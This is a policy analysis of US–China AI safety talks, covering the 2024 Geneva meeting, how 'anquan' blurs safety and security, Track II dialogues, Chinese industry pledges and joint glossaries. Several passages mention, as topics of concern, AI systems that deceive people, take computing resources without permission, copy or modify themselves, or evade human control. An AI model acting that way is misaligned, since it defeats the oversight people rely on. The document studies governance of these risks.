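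Foreign readers also mostly saw a softer version of the Chinese protest. Keaten and Chan, writing for the Associated Press, quoted "restrictions and pressure", as did Geopolitechs and *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. The official English version is "restrictions and repression". "Suppression" might be the best translation, since "repression" in English usually means what a government does to its own people.

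### Who was in the room

Two years later, American writers had come to attribute the disappointing result to differences between the two delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a "mismatch" between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

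The published delegation lists do not fit this well. Both governments name the same six Chinese bodies:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which writes rules for generative AI
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
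- the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office

Only the first and last of these deal mainly with foreign policy. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Its leaders both held policy posts: Tarun Chhabra was the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department administers export controls but also housed the US AI Safety Institute, so its officials could have brought either kind of expertise.

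Judged only by the institutions represented, the Chinese delegation looks at least as technical as the American one. But the lists identify offices, and the only people they name are the chairs. A science ministry can send an engineer or someone from its international department, and participants would have known which it sent. The choice of chair also partly supports the later account. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, was the foreign ministry's director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting as part of its relations with Washington.

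Early press coverage may have contributed to the impression that the Chinese delegation lacked specialists. Dou, Han and TechCentral named only the foreign ministry and the planning commission on the Chinese side. The other four bodies became public with the readouts.

The lists contradict the claim that China sent only diplomats, but diplomats may still have led the Chinese side and done most of the talking. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military applications of AI. American officials planned to raise that subject, but neither readout mentions it. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar whom Han interviewed before the talks, did not expect them to cover it in depth.

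### What participants remembered

The fullest account from inside the meeting is a May 2026 Los Angeles Times article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, which draws on four people who attended. They recalled that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

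If this is right, the Chinese delegates understood the American argument well enough to reject it. If they had heard "safety" as "national security", they would probably have answered a different point instead of calling the danger theoretical. If the interpreter used the term shikong (loss of control), confusion would also have been unlikely.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper a similar explanation. He said Chinese officials regarded the American conversation about misalignment and loss of control as "a bit abstract" and less relevant to the way AI was spreading through China's economy. He thought they naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Both explanations concern priorities and trust, and neither depends on a misunderstood word. There is more evidence about what Chinese and American experts include under AI safety when they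 meet unofficially.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in very advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. In his view, the delegates may have called the danger theoretical as a bargaining tactic rather than out of conviction, perhaps because China was behind in the AI race and did not want to discuss limits.

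These recollections have weaknesses. The named speakers are all from the American side, and the recollections date from two years after the talks, when former officials were arguing about how the next talks should go. The high hopes are also hard to reconcile with the briefing, in which officials told reporters to expect no results, though governments often hope for more in private than they promise in public. No comparable Chinese account has balanced them. The day after the talks, the state-run newspaper *Global Times* reported in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" was the obstacle, but it attributed this view to experts, not delegates.

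### What the interpreters may have said

Neither government has published a transcript, a detailed agenda or the names of most delegates. Outsiders do not know how the interpreters translated "safety", whether they did so consistently, or whether anyone asked what it meant. They also do not know whether the interpreting was simultaneous, as it was when Biden met Xi in Peru that November. Xi opened that meeting by asking Biden to put on his earpiece, according to the White House's *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China in Lima* (2024).

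The word anquan would have mattered most if the Americans asked how China defines safety, as they had told reporters they would. In Chinese, the question would naturally become how China defines anquan. A Chinese official could have answered honestly with the holistic national security concept, which ranges from political stability to the supply of chips. The Americans would have taken this as an evasive reply to a technical question, while the Chinese delegates would have thought they had answered it.

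It is not known whether such an exchange took place. Neither readout defines safety or risk, so if the two sides compared definitions, they did not make the results public. The four participants did not describe a confusion of this kind either, though they might not have noticed one.

### Why there was no second round

China called the Geneva talks the first meeting of a dialogue, and the United States spoke of keeping lines of communication open, but neither government's readout gave a date for another meeting. The two governments then held no formal dialogue on AI for two years, as Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, noted in September 2026.

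Neither side got what it wanted from the talks. Singer mentions that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" exchange, in which the United States would have eased export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. This left the Chinese side with little prospect of progress on its main complaint. The Americans had found little Chinese interest in the risks they considered most serious. More careful language could have made these positions clearer but would not have reconciled them.

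The two governments also worked to different timetables. Sullivan believed that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, accepted in principle that AI required some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. They expected a long process, and the US presidential election was less than six months away. The RSIS commentary warned a week after Geneva that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan later urged the incoming team to continue them but found that it "didn't seem particularly interested". The two governments did not agree on a new dialogue until May 2026.

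### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one more understanding on AI before Biden left office. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement together before.

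The Chinese version has the same meaning. In Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), the two leaders stress the need for "human control, instead of AI," over the decision. Neither version uses "safety" or "security." Both specify who must control which decision, so a translator does not have to choose between the two readings of anquan.

According to the White House, the leaders also agreed, in more general terms, on the need to "improve AI safety and international cooperation". Xinhua's two-paragraph report mentions international cooperation in both the headline and the text, but not AI safety. The two Woodside readouts differed in the same way a year earlier.

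Agreement on the nuclear sentence had taken time and needed more than precise wording. The United States had committed to human control in 2022, and an American official publicly urged China to do the same in May 2024. China's policy experts supported keeping humans involved, Tong Zhao told Han that month, but the subject was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, since it had refused to sign a similar text from a meeting in Seoul. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he answered, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

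MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the statement was easier to make because neither side gave anything up. Each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge, so the diplomats had to negotiate only when and where to announce it. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He called the statement a step on both "AI safety" and nuclear risk reduction. Here "safety" again covers more than an AI system's own failures, because a government that gave a machine this decision would be making a military choice.

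The Los Angeles Times described this sentence too broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Command and control also includes the sensors, warning systems and communications that inform a leader's decision, and the two presidents did not mention any of these. A military could use AI to analyse signs of an incoming attack and still keep to the text, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

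## What each side meant by AI safety in unofficial dialogues

Experts who attend Track II meetings write about them more freely than officials write about Geneva. Some describe Chinese and American participants who all said "AI safety" but had different dangers in mind. None has published a transcript, and they rarely mention which language participants spoke, so their accounts are better evidence of the difference than of its cause.

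### A participant's account

The fullest comparison appeared in May 2026 in the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in some of these exchanges. The writer reported being struck by how differently the two sides understood "AI safety".

Chinese policymakers and industry people talked mainly about matters they already had to deal with, including American chip restrictions, the duty to file a model with the regulator before launch, content rules, rules for chatbots that imitate people, and copyright in training data. The Americans talked about frontier models (the most capable ones), catastrophes, and loss of control over AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. They wanted to discuss whether a model might learn to deceive people or start using computing resources without permission. Some proposed that both countries build an off switch into their most advanced systems.

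Chinese experts pointed out that several Chinese agencies already regulate AI, while the United States has no federal AI law, and some asked why Americans kept presenting themselves as the leaders on AI safety. Others suspected that Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on restrictions when it is large. The Americans replied that a California law and consumer protection rules already covered AI, and that a catastrophe in the United States would soon reach China.

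In the account, the word *anquan* could have done the most harm in the argument over which country regulates AI more. People can honestly say that China is ahead if they count filing and content rules as AI safety, or that the US is ahead if they count only tests for dangerous abilities.

The writer, though, puts lack of trust first among the obstacles and does not blame translation. The account also compares Chinese policymakers and businesspeople with American "experts", so some of the difference may come from their jobs. A manager who needs regulatory approval for a chatbot and a researcher who studies deceptive models would probably have different priorities even if they shared a language.

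Chips can also come up without a broad reading of anquan. The Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy, for example, put semiconductors, AI and mobile networks on the same agenda in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Chinese experts are also not the only ones who connect chips with AI safety. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a debate among specialists in US–China technology policy over whether a safety dialogue requires tighter or looser export controls.

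### Supply chains, terrorists and containment

In January 2024, two Tsinghua researchers, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, suggested topics for the first official talks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published their article, *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, in Chinese and English side by side. The article divides AI anquan governance into traditional and non-traditional anquan. The English text translates anquan as "safety" in "AI safety governance" but as "security" in "security fields", so the subject seems to change in the middle of a sentence.

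Wang and Zhu's list of non-traditional anquan issues includes ways to identify AI-generated videos, joint action against crime and terrorism to protect political stability, and restraint in using export controls that could disrupt the AI supply chain. CSIS's introduction describes the planned talks as about the risks of advanced AI systems. An American who expected to discuss those risks would find much of the list off topic.

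The word probably does matter in this case, because supply chains fit easily into AI anquan once it includes non-traditional anquan. But the paper also shows an understanding of the American worry about loss of control, for which it uses the word shikong. It summarises the Western warnings but treats them as far-fetched, describing the idea of a super-AI wiping out humanity as having "a certain color of science fiction and romanticism".

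The two sides' expectations also differ over terrorism. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk conversation from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Americans who want to make AI safety concrete quickly turn to terrorists with biological weapons, while people in China have been more sceptical of such risks. Sheehan tentatively suggests that this is because Beijing worries less about foreign terrorists than about foreign states, above all the United States.

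Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, disagreed. Gewirtz thinks the Party plans for the worst in everything, and that it was calm about AI-made weapons because it assumed AI adds little to existing capabilities. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, added that people in China can hardly discuss terrorism in public, which would make them look less worried than they are. None of the three mentioned translation.

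R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, has a different impression. In a July 2026 Brookings podcast, he said that Chinese experts were among those who had called the combination of AI and biology an area of real concern. Experts who join such a dialogue may worry about this more than their colleagues at home do.

Some Chinese listeners take American talk of AI safety to mean containing China. Kimmel mentions a commentary in Chinese state media that accuses the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 roundup of views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says that "AI security" should not become an all-purpose justification for treating open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security matters.

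Americans make much the same complaint about anquan, that the other side stretches a word for danger to cover rivalry. The roundup gives Cai's remark only in English. If the original used "AI anquan", the translator could also have written "AI safety", and Cai would have seemed to criticise safety researchers instead of the officials who restrict trade.

Other participants play down the gap. Xiao Qian of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, reports that many experts on both sides have similar concerns. Xiao (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that Track II talks have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and the clarification of terms. After fourteen rounds of the Brookings dialogue, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the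 U.S.* In one chapter, Sun Chenghao lists loss of control, models that people cannot interpret, and AI-related biosecurity among the challenges the two countries share.

Both authors work for an institute that promotes dialogue, and they wrote in English when official talks were about to resume, so they had reasons to stress agreement. But an American safety researcher would recognise most of the dangers they name.

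### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge called 人工智能安全承诺 (commitments on AI anquan). The English version uses the phrase "AI safety and security". Analysts disagree about whether the signatories promised roughly what Western companies call AI safety.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the Chinese companies' pledge mostly matches the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In both, companies promise to red-team their models (have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for security. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text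 directly inspired the Chinese one.

The pledge's backers strengthen this case. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the pledge, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work on it. Recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer adds that Beijing often issues a domestic version of an idea, in Party language, before it joins an international effort. Beijing published the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. On this view, foreigners should not read too much into the political vocabulary.

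Singer also notes that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines (levels of danger at which a company must act), while the Chinese pledge contains more on the security of data and infrastructure and has a line on open-source projects.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks China's binding standards are a better guide to what the companies meant. Ten of the seventeen signatories had input into the March 2025 standards, which put political content at the top of their list of 31 anquan risks. Work on the standards had started by February 2024, so the signatories knew about them when they made the pledge.

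The standards also call for red-teaming, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions that developers update every month. One of the bodies that drafted the standards helped write a set of sample questions, in which Taiwan's democratisation counts as a threat to national unity. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had red-teamed a model after checking mainly for forbidden opinions.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek chatbots named none and praised government policy. Alibaba's recommended some but also spoke favourably of the government. This was a one-question demonstration, but the answers are consistent with the standards.

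Singer and Colville could both be right. Colville shows what Chinese law requires companies to check first, but doesn't show that the pledge adds nothing to those requirements. Companies that already have to test for political content gain little by promising to do so again, although they may sign a pledge just to please a ministry.

Chinese regulators have also put both kinds of risk into the same document. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes requirements for generative AI that the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024. The committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, and it listed content that violates core socialist values among the main anquan risks.

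The tests that companies run are better evidence than their promises, and Chinese laboratories are behind on testing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research showing that these laboratories know of American tests for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted them. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closer to American and British practice.

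Colville names Sheehan among those who see Chinese views converging with Western ones. But Sheehan told ChinaTalk in 2026 that Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near" the American level. In Sheehan's account, Chinese companies already have so much compliance work that they do not add voluntary tests, whereas American companies have had few legal duties and put their effort into voluntary testing.

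### Studies that compare documents

Wasil and Durgin mostly avoided the ambiguity of anquan by searching for narrower terms. They started with 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. From the results they picked further keywords, including 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They prioritized statements by officials and by academics who advise them, and did a similar search for the United States.

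Some Chinese scientists shared the main American fears. Computer scientists at Peking University, for instance, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. The main difference was that the Chinese material also covered illegal and "unhealthy" content.

These results show that Chinese experts have the words and concepts to discuss extreme AI risks. They do not show how common fears of such risks are, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged them and say their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive.

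In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the two countries one risk at a time. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages using a list of risks and policies adapted from a Georgetown University archive. Two of the researchers separately judged how far the countries agreed on each item, then settled their own differences by discussion.

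| Agreement | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

A Chinese state-linked think tank that evaluates models put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. In that scheme, the danger is that a model will produce forbidden text. President Biden's executive order instead focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could find online.

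The two approaches can give opposite results for the same model. A model that recites textbook chemistry may fail the first test and pass the second. Another that avoids every banned phrase may pass the first but fail the second because it helps an expert past a difficult step. The think tank later renamed its category "bottom lines/red lines".

Siddiqui and colleagues also found some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more discussion of these risks in the United States. That matches the Geopolitechs writer's impression. The study's summary has no entry for dependence on foreign chips or for political content, so the two countries' concerns may look more similar in the study than they would at a meeting. The researchers also left out reports by think tanks, where many Track II participants work, and relied heavily on Biden's order, which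 has since been rescinded.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes a related project, AIR 2024, which drew a single list of 314 risks from European, American and Chinese regulations and the policies of 16 companies. This suggests that people can compare risks across countries without first agreeing on what "safety" means.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied the word itself. They moved a window 15 words wide through policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which words tended to occur near anquan in Chinese and near "safety" in English. Their score is normalised pointwise mutual information:

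NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 1 if the two words only appear together and 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict.

The word closest to anquan was "stability" (0.24), followed by "evaluation" and "rights". In the American texts, the words closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). Guo and Zhang conclude that the two governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, so better communication alone would not bring their policies into line.

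The data are too thin for such a strong conclusion. The published scores imply about 2,000 windows for the American texts and 6,000 for the Chinese. "Robustness" and "reliability" each occur in only 15 of the American windows. A single mention of a word would produce that number, because the word appears in 15 consecutive windows as the window moves through the text. The American result may therefore depend on one or two sentences.

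The comparison is also uneven because Guo and Zhang match anquan with "safety" alone. A fair English counterpart would combine "safety" and "security", and would probably be closer to words about public order and the state.

### Four explanations

According to Brookings (2025), participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue found early on that the lack of shared definitions made it harder to understand each other's views precisely, so they compiled glossaries. This is the most direct testimony that language made understanding harder, but it concerns AI terms in general, not anquan specifically.

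Zhao gives an example of an argument that is hard to express with anquan. Engineers who worry that hackers could cause accidents say in English, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Translating both adjectives as anquan turns this into "if it is not anquan, it is not anquan". A Chinese speaker can avoid the problem with a longer phrase, but an interpreter working at speed may not.

Xu and Sun (2024) observed in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. They warned that this could narrow the talks to geopolitics and national security at the expense of technical safety. The Americans in the Brookings dialogue also treat AI as a national security subject. Edelman says the two countries are united by anxiety about AI's effect on "our collective national security". A Chinese expert who talks about national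 anquan is therefore on topic at such a meeting.

The department chosen to lead official talks can skew them in a similar way. The foreign ministry's North America specialists led the Chinese side at Geneva, although Geopolitechs noted in 2024 that the ministry's arms control department handles global negotiations on AI.

A small poll by Kimmel suggests that people's careers affect what they think talks can achieve. Seven former US officials with experience of official dialogues with China, and six people from Track II or AI safety work, rated twelve possible topics for value and feasibility. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix security holes in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The evidence is weak because Kimmel polled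 only thirteen people, found through professional contacts and referrals.

Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, thinks that governments and companies deliberately define AI risk to suit themselves. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American technology companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

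If Dong is right, participants may know what the other side means by "safety" and still press their own meaning. But poor planning can also make people talk past each other. Ryan Hass of Brookings says the governments came to Geneva with different expectations because the diplomatic preparation had been poor.

Some differences between the two sides reflect real disagreement about which risks matter. Wang and Zhu's remark about science fiction is an example. The gap in testing is another, if Chinese laboratories skip the tests because they think the danger is remote rather than because they lack time. Sheehan describes the Chinese government as undecided. People involved in revising China's AI Safety Governance Framework told Sheehan in 2025 that such risks were on the agenda, but they did not yet know what they thought about them.

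Xiao (2026) says in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are "less technical than political". Among other things, Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. That would help if the problem is distrust or bargaining, but not if it is an ambiguous word.

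### Telling the explanations apart

The four causes can operate together. For example, a diplomat who thinks loss of control is unlikely may welcome a broad word that lets the conversation move to chips. But each cause leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The word | The gap shrinks when everyone speaks English, or when Chinese speakers say shikong instead of anquan | Fluent English speakers on both sides still mean different things by "AI safety" |
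| Ministries and professions | Chinese and American scientists agree with each other more than with their own diplomats | People in the same job still divide by country |
| Steering | An institution stresses different risks abroad and at home, or changes its emphasis when export controls change | Priorities stay the same whatever is up for negotiation |
| Real disagreement | The gap persists with precise terms and appears in budgets and tests | Both sides test for and spend money on the same dangers |

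Some of this evidence already exists, but it is hard to interpret. Xiao and Sun, writing in English, describe AI safety much as Americans do, which supports the view that the word anquan explains the two sides' differences. Senior scientists from both countries have signed joint statements about specific dangers, which supports the view that profession explains them. However, Chinese experts who write in English or sign such statements have usually read the Western research and may have chosen to take part because they agree with it, so their agreement may have little to do with the language they use.

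A better test would vary only the language among similar people. Researchers could ask bilingual Chinese experts to list the five most important risks, randomly assigning some to answer in English about "AI safety" and others to answer in Chinese about AI anquan. A third group could answer in Chinese about shikong. If the first two groups' lists differed, the language would have some effect, although people asked in English might also imagine a foreign reader and adjust their answers. If both groups' lists began with chips and content rules, the English word would have made little difference.

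Comparisons with other countries could also help. Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and Singapore use anquan but live under different governments, so they should share the mainland's pattern if the word causes it. German has one word, Sicherheit, for both safety and security. If German experts have no special difficulty discussing loss of control with Americans, using one word for both concepts cannot be enough to cause the problem.

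Organisers of Track II meetings could collect simpler evidence themselves. They could record each speaker's language and job and which word the interpreter chose, then publish the totals without names.

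## Glossaries for nuclear arms and for AI

Nuclear experts dealt with the same kind of problem years before AI was on the agenda by writing joint glossaries, in which both sides approve a single text. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue took these as a precedent but chose parallel glossaries, in which each side writes its own definitions of the same terms. Readers can compare the two AI lists to see where Chinese and American experts differ, for example on loss of control. Neither side appears to have defined safety, security or anquan.

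### The nuclear glossaries

Two groups of scientists, from the US National Academies and the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, wrote the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), which contains about 1,000 terms. The groups had been discussing arms control, nuclear energy and regional security with each other for 20 years. Their parent bodies share the copyright.

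Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) includes "active defense" and "nuclear explosion" among its examples of terms that need defining. In Chinese military writing, active defense (积极防御) refers to China's overall strategy, while American officers often use the English phrase for shooting down incoming missiles. Negotiators who want to ban nuclear explosions also have to agree on what counts as one.

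According to the National Academies, this unofficial work led to an official glossary by the P5, the five countries that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the five said they wanted agreed definitions to make their consultations more efficient, and set up a working group, which China led. According to a later P5 statement on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the group's experts met in Beijing in September 2013 and set milestones for finishing a first version by the treaty's 2015 review conference.

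The five governments met the deadline. China submitted the glossary on their behalf with the Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015), which the UN issued in its six official languages. China also submitted the second edition for the group, in a working paper by the P5 (2021).

The governments' glossary came seven years after the scientists' book. The governments also had advantages that AI negotiators lack: an existing treaty whose words they needed to interpret, a regular forum for discussing them, and a conference every few years that served as a deadline.

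### Two Chinese terms in nuclear work

The National Academies say the 2008 glossary was meant to improve communication about nuclear "safety and security", the two ideas that anquan combines. Nuclear specialists can separate them in Chinese. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 核安全 (he anquan) in its Chinese publications for nuclear safety, which is about preventing accidents and protecting people from radiation. It uses 核安保 (he anbao) for nuclear security, which is about theft of nuclear material, sabotage and other deliberate acts.

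Chinese politicians have not always followed the specialists' usage. World leaders held four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, mainly on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. The IAEA's Chinese term for this work is anbao, but officials used the more general anquan in the Chinese name for the summits, 核安全峰会, perhaps because it was more familiar or because it fitted the Chinese term for national security.

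### Would anbao work for AI?

If AI specialists adopted Zhao's proposal to use anbao for security, they could write 人工智能安全 for AI safety and 人工智能安保 for AI security. The new term would suit the parts of AI security that resemble guarding a nuclear plant, such as controlling who enters a data centre, vetting staff and preventing the theft of model weights.

Anbao would suit other parts of AI security less well. It suggests guards and patrols, and Chinese companies already sell "smart anbao" (智能安保), meaning surveillance cameras and patrol robots. Many readers would therefore take 人工智能安保 to mean security work done by AI. The Chinese word for cybersecurity, used in the title of the Cybersecurity Law, contains anquan, so an engineer protecting a model from hackers would have to use anbao for the model and anquan for the network it runs on.

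Misuse would still be as hard to classify as it is in English, because a word for guarding something sounds odd when nobody has broken in.

The main difficulty for diplomats is that adopting anbao would remove only one meaning from anquan, which would still cover political content, dependence on foreign chips and the rest of national security. With both words, an interpreter at Geneva could have distinguished a hacked model from a faulty one, but anquan would still have included export controls.

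Drafters could use anbao (安保) in the Chinese text of a single agreement, such as one on protecting model weights, and define it there without changing general Chinese usage. General adoption would probably need an institution like the IAEA, which publishes in Chinese and whose members have to use its documents, but AI has no such institution.

### Why the AI glossaries are parallel

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams wanted glossaries because they lacked shared definitions. They had tried something similar before. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings Institution webinar with members of both teams, Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, recalled that before the first meetings each side circulated memos on how it understood a topic.

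Meserole thought the most useful memos were about the ways AI systems fail. If Americans believe the Chinese do not know about these failures, they will expect China to deploy AI without proper safeguards, and may cut corners themselves to keep up. Chinese experts could reason the same way about the United States. Once both teams had put their knowledge in writing, this argument for rushing was harder to make.

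The two institutions described the glossary project differently. Tsinghua CISS discussed it in its April 2024 report under the heading "Standardizing AI Terminology" and announced plans for a comprehensive manual. Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and American experts 42. CISS wrote that 25 had achieved "joint interpretation", which sounds like the start of a joint glossary.

Brookings wrote in the same week that the teams were not looking for a "lowest common denominator". When the teams met in Munich on 18 February 2024, they compared how each country's government agencies defined six terms, most of them about weapons and autonomy. "Joint interpretation" may therefore have meant only that both sides would interpret the same term. CISS's first list has 26 entries, close to the 25 terms in its report, and the American experts defined most of them separately.

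Some participants still hoped for a joint text. Xiao Qian of CISS told the webinar that the P5 had published their glossary in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions, and asked why China and the United States could not agree on one too. The 2022 glossary was the second edition, and the first took less time. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, was more interested in the differences. Dong said the experts could compare definitions to map where their perceptions of risk diverged and find out why. In a later article, Dong called consensus on a unified framework for AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary".

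Parallel lists are quicker to produce because neither side has to give up a definition its government uses. They also keep disagreements visible, whereas people drafting a joint text may drop a disputed term or define it vaguely enough for both sides to accept. But parallel lists can't settle an argument about what a term means, because each side can quote its own list.

### Three rounds of definitions

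Both institutions published their first lists on 30 August 2024. The Brookings Institution (2024) calls its glossary a "living document" and has added to it twice. The American experts took definitions from government publications where they could, many of them from the Defense Department, but present none as official. CISS drew on military dictionaries, national standards and Chinese diplomatic papers. Its working group of 14 included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Most of the terms in this round were about weapons, unmanned vehicles and command.

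The next round dealt with risk. The two teams proposed 20 terms in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings published its nine in March:

- catastrophic risk and existential risk
- AI controllability and AI governability
- intentional and unintentional escalation
- out-of-control AI-powered military crisis
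- strategic stability
- dual-use technology

Both sides published definitions of loss of control on 20 January 2026. The American definition is a single sentence, while the Chinese one, by the military law specialist Li Qiang, is a bilingual paper that also covers preventive measures and comparisons with international law.

### Weapons and human control

The American experts define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. Instead of giving such a definition, CISS repeats the Chinese government's division of autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns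 to do things that people did not predict.

Suppose an armed drone chooses its own targets while an operator watches and can call it off. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not "unacceptable" under the Chinese one because the operator can stop it. A Chinese delegate who supports a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons may therefore have far fewer weapons in mind than an American listener expects.

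The lists also differ on "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about such weapons. Brookings adopts three conditions from a paper by the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and the operators' training must also make effective control possible.

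CISS notes that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term and comes from academic papers. CISS understands it to mean that a person gives confirmation at critical points, such as when the system verifies a target and before it strikes, so that the decision does not rest entirely on sensors or software. In the Chinese edition, the person gives "final confirmation" (最后确认). That edition also translates the phrase as 有目的的人类控制, which is closer to "purposeful human control".

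An operator who approves every strike in two seconds, with no time to look at the evidence, gives the confirmation that CISS describes but does not make the informed decision that Brookings requires. A commander who studies an area and then sends in a weapon that selects its own targets might meet the Brookings requirement, but nobody would have confirmed each strike. In the webinar, Dong mentioned this term as one where the teams were trying to understand each other's military cultures and attitudes to risk as well as find a definition.

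### Transparency and other familiar words

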